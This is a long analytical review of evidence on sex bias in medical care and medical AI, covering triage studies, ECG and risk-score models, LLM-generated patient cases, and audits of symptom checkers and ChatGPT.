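*International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* (2026), a review of 21 articles on muscle and joint pain, reports that clinicians were more likely to see women's pain as exaggerated, emotional or not urgent, especially when the pain was new and neither an examination nor a scan explained it. One of the articles found the reverse, that clinicians considered women credible when they reported more pain. The stronger bias when pain was unexplained fits the Lausanne exam, in which the signs of lung cancer were clear and students suspected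 it about equally often in the man and the woman.

The age of the patient may matter too. Only one of the nine studies in *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain* found no effect of gender on how students perceived pain, and it used a film of a child having blood taken. The child did not look clearly male or female, and the researchers changed only the name. Students may apply beliefs about stoic men and emotional women less to children, or a name alone may be too weak a cue.

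### Missed strokes

Missed strokes are easier to find in patient records than undertreated pain, which leaves little trace, because the patient often comes back. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (David Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2014) examined emergency visits in the 30 days before stroke admissions in nine US states. It counted a stroke as probably missed if staff had sent the patient home with a diagnosis of harmless headache or dizziness. There were 2,243 such cases, about 1.2% of stroke admissions. Women's odds of a probable miss were about a third higher than men's (the odds ratio for men was 0.75). The difference by age was much larger, with patients of 75 and over having about a fifth of the odds of those under 45.

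This looks like diagnostic substitution, with migraine in place of panic. Migraine is about three times as common in women, so a doctor who sees a woman with a bad headache will often be right to suspect it. The doctor errs by looking no further when she also has signs that migraine does not usually cause. But the method may overstate the gap, because some patients sent home with a headache diagnosis had only a headache, and then had an unrelated stroke two or three weeks later. Women go to hospital with migraine more often, so more of these coincidences will occur in women.

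Women and men with a recognised stroke can get much the same care. Veenhuizen and O'Malley's review includes a Norwegian study of patients in a large trial of thrombolysis, which uses drugs to dissolve clots. The average time from arrival to injection was 37.0 minutes for one sex and 38.6 for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients enter such a trial only after someone suspects a stroke, so the result does not cover people who were sent home.

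### The same knee in a man and a woman

Researchers can avoid many of the problems with records by sending patients who present the same case to real doctors. Cornelia Borkhoff and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of patients' sex on physicians' recommendations for total knee arthroplasty*, trained one man and one woman with moderate knee arthritis to describe the same symptoms. Each saw 38 family doctors and 33 orthopaedic surgeons in Ontario. Of the doctors, 67% recommended a knee replacement to the man and 33% to the woman.

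This gap is much larger than in most of the experiments with filmed or written cases. It is hard to attribute to risk, because a moderately arthritic knee causes the same pain and stiffness in women and men, and women benefit from the operation too. Still, the study used only one man and one woman, and something else about either of them could have influenced the doctors, as may have happened with one actress in Schulman's angiography experiment.

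Doctors may also have guessed what each patient wanted. Some believe that women are more reluctant to have surgery, and women do often have knee replacements at a later stage of the disease. But a doctor who does not offer a woman the operation cannot know whether she would have accepted it.

### Conditions overlooked in men

Osteoporosis, the loss of bone strength that leads to fractures, is more common in women after the menopause, and many people think of it as a women's disease. *Undertreatment of osteoporosis in men with hip fracture* (Kiebzak et al., 2002) followed 363 patients aged 50 or over at a Texas hospital. A hip fracture at that age is strong evidence of weak bones, but only 4.5% of the men left hospital with any treatment for osteoporosis, compared with 27% of the women. Within a year, 32% of the men and 17% of the women had died. This does not show that the lack of treatment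 caused the men's higher death rate, since men who break a hip tend to be in poorer health. Doctors also neglected the disease in women, most of whom left without treatment. But the gap between men and women resembles the one in heart disease, with the sexes reversed. Companies tested most of the drugs on women, doctors learned to look for the disease in women, and men with the same fracture were treated less often.

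Depression is harder to judge, because no scan or blood test can confirm who has it. Women get the diagnosis about twice as often as men, while men in the United States die by suicide nearly four times as often as women. *The experience of symptoms of depression in men vs women* (Lisa Martin, Harold Neighbors and Derek Griffith, 2013) used a US national survey to test whether the usual list of symptoms misses depression in men. On a scale that included anger, heavy drinking and risk taking, 26.3% of the men and 21.9% of the women had depression. Combining these symptoms with the traditional ones gave rates of 30.6% for men and 33.3% for women, and the difference was no longer significant.

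A scale built from problems more common in men will identify more men as depressed. Anger and drinking may be how some men express depression, but they may also be separate problems, and the survey cannot distinguish the two. A Swedish study in Veenhuizen and O'Malley's review found that men diagnosed with depression were more likely to get medication than women with the same diagnosis. So if men are disadvantaged, it is probably before diagnosis. The difference in medication could also arise because doctors diagnose only the more severe cases in men.

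Eating disorders are also more common in women, but men have them more often than the stereotype suggests. James Hudson and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence and correlates of eating disorders in the National Comorbidity Survey Replication*, interviewed a representative sample of US adults. They found that 0.9% of women and 0.3% of men had had anorexia at some point in their lives, 1.5% and 0.5% bulimia, and 3.5% and 2.0% binge eating disorder. Men made up about a quarter of the people with anorexia or bulimia and more than a third of those with binge eating disorder. Until 2013, the standard US manual of psychiatric diagnoses listed the absence of menstrual periods among the criteria for anorexia. This criterion applied only to women who had begun to menstruate, so men could still be diagnosed, but it may have strengthened the idea that anorexia is a women's disease.

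### Triage at one Boston hospital

Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, studied 389,835 visits to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. They matched men with women who had similar complaints, pain scores, vital signs, arrival times, modes of arrival and recent visits. Men had 1.16 times the odds of an urgent triage rating (Emergency Severity Index 1 or 2). If nurses rated 35% of women as urgent, they would rate about 38% of comparable men as urgent.

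Men also had 1.16 times the odds of admission, even after further adjustment for the triage rating, later vital signs and the seriousness of the final diagnosis. They were less likely than women to have a long stay in the department before admission. The gap in urgent ratings between men and women appeared among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, with odds ratios between 1.10 and 1.24. The gap between Black and white patients was larger, with Black patients having 0.76 times the odds of an urgent rating.

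The matching cannot account for what the nurse saw but did not record. Two patients' records may both show "abdominal pain, 7 out of 10" and a normal pulse, while one patient is grey and doubled over. If men wait longer than women before coming to hospital, more of the men will be in that state, and nurses will be right to rate them as more urgent. Coggan and colleagues did not try to judge which ratings were correct.

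### An AI copy of the triage nurses

To find out whether nurses respond to a patient's sex, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained an LLM to imitate nurses and then tested the LLM, as described in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*. They started with 464,989 adult visits to the Bordeaux University Hospital emergency department and removed older and incomplete records, the most urgent cases, and anything specific to one sex, such as pregnancy or prostate disease. This left 144,888 visits, each with a nurse's note and an urgency rating from 2 (most urgent of those remaining) to 5.

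The team trained several models on half of the visits to predict the nurse's rating. Mistral NeMo, the model they used for the main test, matched the nurse's rating exactly about two-thirds of the time. They then had a second LLM rewrite the notes of the other 72,444 visits to swap each patient's gender, leaving everything else unchanged. Two people checked 500 of the rewritten records and found none in which the LLM had invented or distorted clinical facts. Mistral NeMo then rated both versions of each case, and its ratings differed in 8.4% of the pairs.

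| | Men rewritten as women | Women rewritten as men |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 40,082 | 32,362 |
| New version rated less urgent | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| New version rated more urgent | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Net change | 1.3 points towards less urgent | 0.8 points towards more urgent |

The paper's main results table puts the four percentages for Bordeaux next to the wrong labels. As printed, they would mean that changing a patient from a man to a woman made the case slightly more urgent, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. The breakdown by triage level in the appendix confirms the arrangement given above.

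Guerra-Adames and colleagues add the two net changes, 1.3 and 0.8, and report that the woman is 2.1 percentage points more likely than the man to get a less urgent rating. But the two figures come from separate halves of the data, and each is already an estimate of the whole gap between a woman and a man with the same case. They should be averaged, not added. Counting pairs gives the same answer. The model rated the woman as less urgent in about 3,450 pairs (1,960 from the first column and 1,490 from the second) and the man as less urgent in about 2,670 (1,440 and 1,230). The directional ratio is therefore about 1.3, and the net gap is

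$$\frac{3{,}450 - 2{,}670}{72{,}444} \approx 1.1\%$$

This agrees with the paper's average difference of 0.011 triage levels. If almost every change is by one level, a net 1.1 changes per 100 pairs gives about that average.

The correction roughly halves the paper's most striking estimate. Guerra-Adames and colleagues multiplied 2.1% by the roughly 10.45 million emergency visits that women make in France each year and got about 220,000 additional cases of undertriage. With 1.1%, the result is about 115,000. Even the lower estimate applies a figure from one hospital, based on fewer than a third of its records, to every emergency department in the country. It also assumes that the man's rating is correct. The study has no independent measure of how urgent each case was, so the model might equally be copying nurses who rate men as too urgent.

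The average gap was small, but it was larger at level 2, where it matters most. The model moved 9.9% of the men it had rated 2 to a less urgent level when their sex was changed to female, compared with 5.4% of the women it had rated 2 when their sex was changed to male. At level 5, where a longer wait does little harm, the gap ran in the other direction.

The team repeated the test on 76,432 visits to the same Boston hospital that Coggan and colleagues studied. The net changes there were 2.0 and 2.5 points, which the paper again adds to get 4.4. The pooled gap is about 2.2. The model's rating changed in 28% of the Boston pairs, so it was much less stable than the Bordeaux model, and its directional ratio was only about 1.2.

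### Whether the copy is evidence about nurses

An LLM could have learned to rate women as less urgent from the general text it was trained on before any hospital records. To test this, Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a smaller model from scratch on the Bordeaux records alone. It also rated women as less urgent, with a gap about two-thirds as large, so most of the effect seems to come from the nurses' ratings and notes.

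That still does not show that the bias is the nurses'. The copy learns whatever link between sex and urgency remains after accounting for the written record, which omits the patient's colour, voice and visible distress. If men tend to look sicker than women with the same note, the nurses will rate them as more urgent, and the copy will learn to do so from the word "man". Swapping that word then changes the copy's rating, though it might not have changed the nurse's. The test therefore has the same weakness as Coggan's matching, though it uses a far more detailed description of each patient.

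An earlier study by the same team, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (2025), offers some evidence against this explanation. It found that the gap was wider when the triage nurse was a woman and narrower when the nurse had more experience. A difference in how ill the patients were should not depend on which nurse was on duty, unless the department gives experienced nurses different patients. The gap was also wider when patients reported more pain, as one would expect if nurses discount women's pain scores.

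The copy could also understate bias. If a stereotype leads a nurse to describe a woman as "anxious", the copy that changes her to a man keeps the word, so the comparison misses the stereotype's effect on the note. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, analysed 1.8 million critical care notes from a large US hospital and found that physicians wrote more about women's emotions and more about men's bodily diagnoses. If triage notes are similar, part of the unequal treatment happens before the rating.

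One result suggests that the rewriting altered the notes in more ways than the human check implied. In a further test, the team removed the separate field for the patient's sex and changed only the words in the note. The model then rated the new version as more urgent more often than less urgent, by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the patient had originally been male or female. Because the shift went in the same direction for both sexes, something in the altered records other than the change of sex must have caused it. The shift was about ten times as large as the gap the study set out to measure. It almost vanished in the main test, but a control in which the LLM rewrote the notes without changing the sex would have shown how much of it was left.

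An experiment on the staff themselves avoids these difficulties. Fabien Coisy and colleagues (2024) showed 1,563 emergency workers the same written case of chest pain with a computer-generated photograph of the patient. The workers rated the case as an emergency 62% of the time when the photograph showed a man and 49% of the time when it showed a woman. This 13-point gap is far larger than the 1.1 points in Bordeaux, but it covers only chest pain, which people associate strongly with men. The Bordeaux gap covers triage in general, but it is an uncertain measure of what nurses believe. Whatever caused it, triage software trained on the Bordeaux records would rate a woman as slightly less urgent than a man with the same notes.

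## How AI systems pick up assumptions about patients' sex

Medical AI systems usually learn assumptions about women from examples rather than from rules written by developers, so their advice can reflect gaps and biases in those examples. Adding women's records to a dataset helps if it had too few women, but not if nurses had rated those women's cases as less urgent than they were.

### Too few women in the training data

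Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors across all its examples. If most of the examples are men, accuracy on men reduces the total error most, so the model may learn little about signs that appear mainly in women. *Women's Cardiovascular Disease and Stroke Risk Stratification*, a review, reports that many AI models of women's heart risk were trained on small datasets or on ones in which women were a minority.

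Models that read ECGs often do worse in women, but usually not by much. In *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026), sensitivity was 1.2% higher in men and specificity 1.7% higher. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* tested a model that detects a narrowed heart valve. The model's specificity was lower in women in every age group, so women without the condition were more likely than men without it to get a false alarm.

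Patel, An and Chen (2026), in *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, compared three models that predict heart failure, using ECGs from 187,694 patients, 48.6% of them women. They measured how often each model correctly ranked two patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Women's and men's scores differed by less than 0.009. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the balanced dataset, but they did not test the explanation by varying the balance. Their results by race suggest that a group's share of the patients does not alone determine how well the models predict for it. Only 9.8% of the patients were Black, yet all three models predicted best for them, perhaps because more of them developed heart failure, giving the models more cases to learn from.

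*Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) varied the share of training data that came from women, using 20%, 50% or 80%, in models that estimate heart rate from a light sensor on the skin. On two test datasets, errors were generally smaller for women. On a third, which had few participants, they were larger for women whatever the training mix.

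Biology explains some of the gap. In *Characterizing acute ischemia via ECG*, the ECG changed less in women than in men when the heart was short of blood. Guidelines already set lower ST-elevation limits for women. Smith, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) used computer simulations to show that female anatomy can hide ECG abnormalities after a heart attack (*Female anatomies disguise ECG abnormalities following myocardial infarction*). A model may therefore do worse in women even if it was trained on as many women as men.

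A model can also seem equally good for both sexes and still miss more women. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm*, Champetier, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a Korean heart attack model on 12,630 European emergency patients. They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. In one group of patients the AUC was 0.80 for women and 0.78 for men, and in the other it was 0.84 for both. But the model rules out a heart attack when its estimated probability is below 2%, and it wrongly ruled out 57 patients, 32 of them women. Women made up 36% of all patients. If they had also had 36% of the heart attacks, equal miss rates would have put about 21 women among the 57.

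The AUC cannot detect this problem because it measures only how well the model ranks patients of the same sex against each other. A model that gives all women somewhat lower scores can rank patients well within each sex while putting more women who are ill below a fixed cutoff. Champetier and colleagues urge caution because the number of missed cases is small, but chance does not easily explain an excess this large.

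The kind of heart attack may explain it. More than half of the missed cases were heart attacks in which another illness starves the heart of oxygen, which women have more often than men. These made up 5% of heart attacks in the Korean data but about a fifth in the European data. The training data may have included enough women but too few heart attacks of this kind.

AI systems that read images show no consistent disadvantage for women. *Evaluating sex bias in artificial intelligence-based echocardiographic analysis* compared an AI system's heart ultrasound measurements with clinicians' and found no significant difference between the sexes in five of seven measures. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on chest X-rays. All three were slightly better at recognising an enlarged heart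 in men. The largest gap was in Gemini's specificity, at 49% for men and 41% for women.

The size of a gap also depends on how researchers measure it. In *FairHealth* (2026), an ECG model had a "disparate impact" of 0.23 between the sexes, meaning it flagged one sex less than a quarter as often as the other. This measure does not account for how common illness was in each sex, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in illness.

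### What the model learns to predict

A model trained on equal numbers of women and men can still be biased if its data record the wrong outcome. The best-known example concerns race and comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software used predicted health costs as a stand-in for need. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs accurately, so checking those predictions would not have revealed the bias.

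The same can happen to women when the records reflect doctors' past decisions rather than whether patients had the disease. If a doctor sends a woman home without a troponin test, her record shows no heart attack even if she had one, and a model learns that symptoms like hers are harmless. Diagnostic criteria can have a similar effect. Skyler St. Pierre of Stanford University, quoted in Scimex's *How do we improve heart disease diagnosis in women?*, said criteria that ignore sex "fail to diagnose women adequately". A model trained on such diagnoses would learn to miss the same women.

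The Bordeaux triage model likewise learned from nurses' past ratings. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a smaller model on the hospital's records alone, and its gap between women and men was about two-thirds as large. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the local records, and general text may add to it. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller model also had a different design and matched the nurses' ratings less closely. It is also weak evidence about general chatbots, which are not trained on one hospital's triage ratings.

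A model can fail women even when it predicts deaths, which are harder to miscount than diagnoses. GRACE, a widely used score for patients with acute coronary syndrome, underestimated women's risk of death in a study of 420,781 European patients, Pulse Today reported. A low-to-intermediate score does not call for early invasive treatment, so the error could keep women from getting an angiogram, according to Cardiovascular Business' *How AI can boost care for female heart attack patients*. The researchers used machine learning to build a new version, GRACE 3.0, that accounts for sex differences and predicts better.

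Scores for healthy people do not show the same weakness. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison* (Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues, 2026) tested three that guidelines recommend (PREVENT, SCORE2 and QRISK3) on data from UK Biobank, a long-term study of British volunteers. Each score has separate formulas for women and men. The AUC was 0.71 to 0.75 for women and 0.68 to 0.69 for men. All three overestimated risk, probably in part because the volunteers are healthier than the average Briton. *Prediction of cardiovascular disease risk in women* followed 3,983 women from the general population and found that PREVENT instead underestimated risk in women over 55 and in those with the highest scores.

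Even an accurate score can put women at a disadvantage if it covers too short a period. In *Potential of earlier primary care health checks for prevention of cardiovascular events*, British researchers looked back at younger adults who had a heart attack or similar event. The men's median predicted risk over 10 years was three times the women's, but their risk over the rest of their lives after those 10 years was only 1.2 times as high. Doctors in Britain consider treatment when the 10-year risk reaches 10%. Among people who would have been eligible for a check in their thirties, every woman and most of the men had scored well below that.

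### The typical heart patient in medical text

LLMs learn mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. If textbooks and case reports usually describe a heart patient as "he", an LLM learns to do the same. *Gender Bias in Diagnosis, Prevention, and Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases* (Al Hamid, Beckett and colleagues, 2024) notes that people have long seen heart disease as a man's disease, and that this has affected doctors' decisions about which women to refer for tests.

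Researchers can test whether a model has picked up assumptions about patients' sex by asking it to invent patients. In 2024 Travis Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 write cases of 18 conditions and compared them with US statistics. For 12 of the 18, the share of women differed from the real share by more than 20 percentage points. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues adapted the method to 15 heart and blood vessel conditions in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (2025), using 15,000 cases from each of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 wrote too many male patients for 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o did so for 11, by an average of 19 points, and wrote too many women for the other four.

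The table also includes figures for GPT-4 from *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) and for the Chinese model Ernie from *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*.

| Condition | Model | Men among real patients | Men in the model's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | GPT-4o | 61% | 93% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | GPT-4 | 34% | 3% |
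| Multiple sclerosis | GPT-4 | 24% | 4% |
| Heart failure | GPT-4 | 50% | 90% |
| High blood pressure | GPT-4 | 49% | 88% |
| High blood pressure, China | Ernie | 42% | 79% |

The models exaggerated real differences in how common heart attack, rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis are in men and women. Heart failure and high blood pressure are about as common in women as in men, so for these the models seem to have made the patient a man by default. In China most people with high blood pressure are women, but Ernie still made most of these patients men.

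The default extends beyond heart disease. In *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions*, one model described about seven boys for every girl, and excluding conditions that mostly affect one sex did not significantly change the ratios. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, seven models wrote artificial health records for 20 diseases, and most of the models got the mix of women and men wrong for 17 or 18 of the diseases. The exceptions included preeclampsia and prostate cancer, which only one sex can have.

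The male default also appears in advice for patients. In *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases*, Khan and Vaidean (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite seven leaflets on preventing heart disease, once for a 55-year-old woman and once for a 55-year-old man. Two of the original leaflets, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Britain's National Health Service, had nothing specific to either sex. GPT-4 added much useful information, such as the effect of menopause on risk. But one leaflet for women called their heart attack symptoms "less common", which treats men's as the norm, and three described women as more prone to stress or more affected by it. The leaflets for men did not describe men this way, though one said men "bottle up emotions". Four of the seven leaflets for men left out erectile dysfunction, an early warning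 sign of heart disease that the prompt was meant to elicit. The study's 14 rewritten leaflets are too few to show how often these problems occur.

### True frequencies applied too strongly

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Docking, Li and colleagues repeated Zack's test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The share of women was more than 20 points off for 10 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and for 12 with DeepSeek-R1, so reasoning brought little or no improvement. Both models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever sex has the disease more often. Docking and colleagues also read 20 samples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which described diseases as "more prevalent in" some group but never gave a figure. The fact that a disease is more common in women, without a figure, gives the model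 no basis for making any of the patients men. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

When a user asks an AI model for a single case, it can be reasonable for the model to choose a patient of the typical sex, as a textbook author might choose a woman to illustrate rheumatoid arthritis. But a teacher who generates a hundred cases this way will show students almost no men with the disease. This reasoning also doesn't justify favouring one sex for heart failure, where neither is typical.

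The exaggeration would do more harm if a model used the same frequencies to diagnose. The chance that a woman has a disease depends on the share of patients with that disease who are women:

$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{woman}) = \frac{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{ill}) \, P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{woman})}$$

Women make up 39% of real heart attack patients but 7% of those in the cases GPT-4o writes. If a woman's true chance of a heart attack is 10%, a model that relied on 7% instead of 39% would estimate her chance at about 2%. It would overestimate a man's chance by about half. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o diagnoses this way, and a model that writes skewed cases may still weigh a patient's symptoms correctly.

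### When nobody states the patient's sex

In an Oxford study, *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex was not given and should make no difference to the first steps of diagnosis. Four models then had to guess whether each patient was male or female. GPT-4o mini chose "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four called every cardiology patient male and every psychiatry patient female.

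Those last two results rest on very few cases. The 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one case, which each model judged ten times. The models also had to guess a sex. Someone who must guess the sex of a heart attack patient, and knows only that most are men, will be right most often by saying "man" every time.

Tsintsiper and colleagues reply that true frequencies cannot explain such uniform answers. Depression and anxiety disorders affect up to two women for every man, which still leaves many male patients. A calculation supports them. The main results come from a temperature of 0.5, a setting that makes a model favour its likelier answer. If a model gives "female" a probability q, then at temperature T it answers "female" with probability

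$$\frac{q^{1/T}}{q^{1/T} + (1-q)^{1/T}}$$

With q = 2/3 and T = 0.5, this is 80%. A model that reproduced the true ratio would therefore answer "male" about twice in ten tries, but none of the four ever answered "male". However, the instruction to give a one-word answer may have pushed the models towards their best guess.

When the researchers let the models decline to answer, GPT-4o mini always declined, Claude declined 84% of the time, Gemini 80% and DeepSeek 58%. Much of the guessing therefore happened because the models had to answer. But a chatbot that declines to name a patient's sex may still give advice that suits one sex better.

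### Clues that remain when the sex field is gone

A model can infer a patient's sex from other data in a record even after the sex itself has been deleted. In *Electrocardiographic sex index*, a model told women's ECGs from men's with an AUC of 0.947. Notes contain clues too, and Ahsan and colleagues cite research in which models could identify a patient's race from notes after every explicit mention of it had been removed.

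A model can also learn a stereotype from text that describes women and men differently. Markowitz found that physicians write more about patients' emotions in notes on women than in notes on men. Krieger and colleagues suggest that if such text often links women's heart symptoms with words such as "anxiety" and "stress", a model may rank psychiatric causes higher for women. They did not test this because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

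The Bordeaux study compared the effects of the sex field and the note's wording. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed the note and changed only the field, the model rated the woman in each pair 0.006 triage levels less urgent on average, about half the gap when both changed. Changing only the note's wording, with the field removed, produced no clear gap. Neither result is very reliable, because the model was trained on complete records and became erratic when part of the record was missing. Without the note, its rating changed in 32% of pairs.

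Ahsan's team recorded the internal activity of OLMo, a small open model, as it read "The patient is Male", and inserted an amplified copy while it wrote cases of multiple sclerosis. This made all of the patients men, when nearly all had been women before. Inserting activity recorded from the word "prostate" in "prostate cancer" had the same effect, and also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nurse and secretary. In this model, then, the internal activity produced by a disease's name can include information about sex, even if the text never mentions it.

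The team then took hospital notes of women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" with "patient", and asked OLMo whether the patient was at risk of depression. In one example, OLMo reported no direct sign of risk when the team inserted the "male" activity, but when they inserted the "female" activity, it cited the patient's anxiety, alcohol withdrawal and eviction, and answered that she might be at risk.

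## Tests of AI advice: the same chest pain described for a man and a woman

In 2019 The Times reported that a British symptom checker gave different advice for a man and a woman with the same symptoms. The app belonged to Babylon Health, which also offered online GP (family doctor) appointments through the National Health Service. According to Sharkey, in *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised*, the woman was a 60-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea. The app suggested a panic attack or pain from inflammation, and advised her to contact her GP within six hours if the symptoms lasted. For a 60-year-old male smoker with the same symptoms, it suggested a heart attack and a trip to the emergency department.

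### Babylon's defence from probability

Babylon replied in a blog post that the checker was "absolutely not a diagnostic tool" and that its purpose was not to highlight "an unlikely and worst-case scenario". *Following from several other posts about gender bias, I offer this*, a post on the patient forum HealthUnlocked, contains more of the reply. The software used epidemiological data to calculate the probability of hundreds of conditions, then displayed those that best matched the symptoms. The company also compared the risk of a 59-year-old woman with that of a 44-year-old man.

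This explains how the app could reach its answers, but a heart attack can still be too likely to ignore when panic is the most likely cause. Of all the women who phoned the Dutch out-of-hours service about chest pain, 5.4% had acute coronary syndrome, and a 60-year-old smoker with sudden pain and nausea is probably at higher risk. The writer of the forum post suggested that the software should first identify conditions that need immediate action.

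The comparison with a younger man doesn't help the company either. If a woman of about 60 has the same risk as a man in his mid-forties, an app that judged by risk would also have suggested a panic attack to a 45-year-old male smoker with these symptoms. That would have been dangerous, because he needs an ECG too. If the app would have sent him to hospital, risk doesn't explain why it didn't send her.

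Sharkey describes another case in which the same method went wrong. The app listed osteoporosis, a bone disease, as a moderately likely cause for a fictional woman who reported a new breast lump. A spokesperson said statistical data had correctly identified osteoporosis as the problem most likely to need attention.

Much of the evidence against Babylon came from David Watkins, a cancer specialist who had posted videos of the chatbot's mistakes under a pseudonym. He had run a similar test on a man and a woman and got the same pair of answers, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11*. But when he demonstrated the app on BBC television in February 2020 by entering an older male smoker with chest pain, it suggested gastritis or a sickle cell crisis and advised him to see his GP within six hours. The app could therefore miss a man's possible heart attack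 too, and one pair of answers is not enough to tell whether an app is biased against women or just unreliable.

Babylon called Watkins a troll and said that only 100 of his 2,400 tests had raised any concern. That is about 4%, but he chose the cases himself, so the figure doesn't show how often the app failed ordinary users. The company also pointed to millions of uses without a single report of harm, but nobody was following up with users, and a woman who stayed at home with a heart attack might never have connected the delay with the app. Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019) reported that the company's clinical innovation director acknowledged in December 2019 that its testing had not yet included clinical trials. The *BMJ* news article *Row over Babylon’s chatbot shows lack of regulation* (2020) described how Watkins's decision to go public reopened the debate about who should check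 such software.

### Three symptom checkers in 2026

Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, ran a more systematic version of the same test on three products. Ada asks follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers, Isabel turns typed symptoms into a ranked list of conditions, and Docus generates a written report. On 25 and 26 March 2026 they entered four cases into each product, once for "John" and once for "Jane", both in their forties and living in the United States. Two cases described acute coronary syndrome, one with chest pressure and one without, and the other two described a blood clot in the lung and a panic attack.

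The table shows where each product ranked a heart attack or acute coronary syndrome. In the lung clot case, only Ada's reported answers included a heart problem.

| Case | Product | John | Jane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary syndrome with chest pressure | Isabel | 1st | 3rd |
| | Docus | High probability | High probability |
| | Ada | 1st, 5 in 10 | 1st, 4 in 10 |
| Coronary syndrome without chest pressure | Isabel | 3rd | 1st |
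| | Docus | High probability | Moderate probability |
| | Ada | 3rd, 6 in 100 | 5th, 3 in 100 |
| Panic attack | Isabel | 5th | 7th |
| | Docus | 2nd, moderate | 3rd, moderate to low |
| | Ada | Not in the top four | Not in the top four |
| Lung clot | Ada | 3rd, 1 in 10 | 1st, 2 in 10 |

The answer differed in eight of these comparisons, and six of the eight gave more weight to a cardiac cause for John. If the direction were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. Khan and Paasche-Orlow report findings in both directions and describe the audit as hypothesis-generating. They entered each case only once, so they could not measure how much the answers vary when the same case is repeated, and they always tested John first.

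Some of the differences matter less than they appear to. In the case without chest pressure, Isabel put a heart attack third for John, but it ranked that below a tear in a coronary artery, which itself causes heart attacks, and a bulge in the aorta. Anyone who read that list would probably go to hospital. For Jane with chest pressure, Isabel put bacterial pneumonia and angina above a heart attack. Ada's estimates of 5 in 10 and 4 in 10 may reflect a real difference in risk at that age, and either risk is high enough to justify calling an ambulance.

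Docus produced the most worrying result. In the case without chest pressure, its report for John said that acute coronary syndrome can cause jaw and back pain "especially in males", and rated the condition highly probable. Its report for Jane said that the syndrome can appear atypically "especially in women", and rated it only moderately probable. The two explanations contradict each other, and the one for Jane is a reason to take her symptoms more seriously. The reports also called immediate medical attention "crucial" for John but prompt evaluation "important" for Jane. A generated explanation may have little to do with how the software reached its rating, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that the rating is sound.

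In this case, Ada ranked hyperventilation first for both patients and gave them the same advice to seek urgent care. For Jane, it added that hyperventilation affects women more often than men and that heart attacks are slightly more common in men. Together with the lower ranking of heart attack, these group comparisons could make her worry less about her heart. Khan and Paasche-Orlow did not test how users react to such remarks. They argue that advice to seek urgent care should depend on a person's absolute risk, not on whether the other sex has a higher risk.

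### Early tests of chatbots

In *ChatGPT Exhibits Gender and Racial Biases in Acute Coronary Syndrome Management*, Zhang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 3.5 three cases: a heart attack with ST elevation, a heart attack without it, and unstable angina. They asked about one test or drug at a time and repeated every question 200 times for each version of the patient.

For both types of heart attack, ChatGPT recommended angiography or a stress test in every run for either sex and when the case did not state the sex. For unstable angina, it did so in 95.5% of runs for the man, 60.5% for the woman and 83% when the sex was not stated. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bias increases where guidelines are less explicit and the model has to rely more on judgment. Their figures for statins do not fit this well. After a heart attack with ST elevation, ChatGPT recommended a high dose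 of the statin atorvastatin in 59% of runs for the man and 26% for the woman. The gap was about as wide for unstable angina (67.5% and 34%), although guidelines clearly recommend high-dose statins after a heart attack.

With 200 repetitions, these gaps are too large to be random variation in ChatGPT's answers. But they all come from three written cases, and another description of unstable angina might have produced a smaller gap or none.

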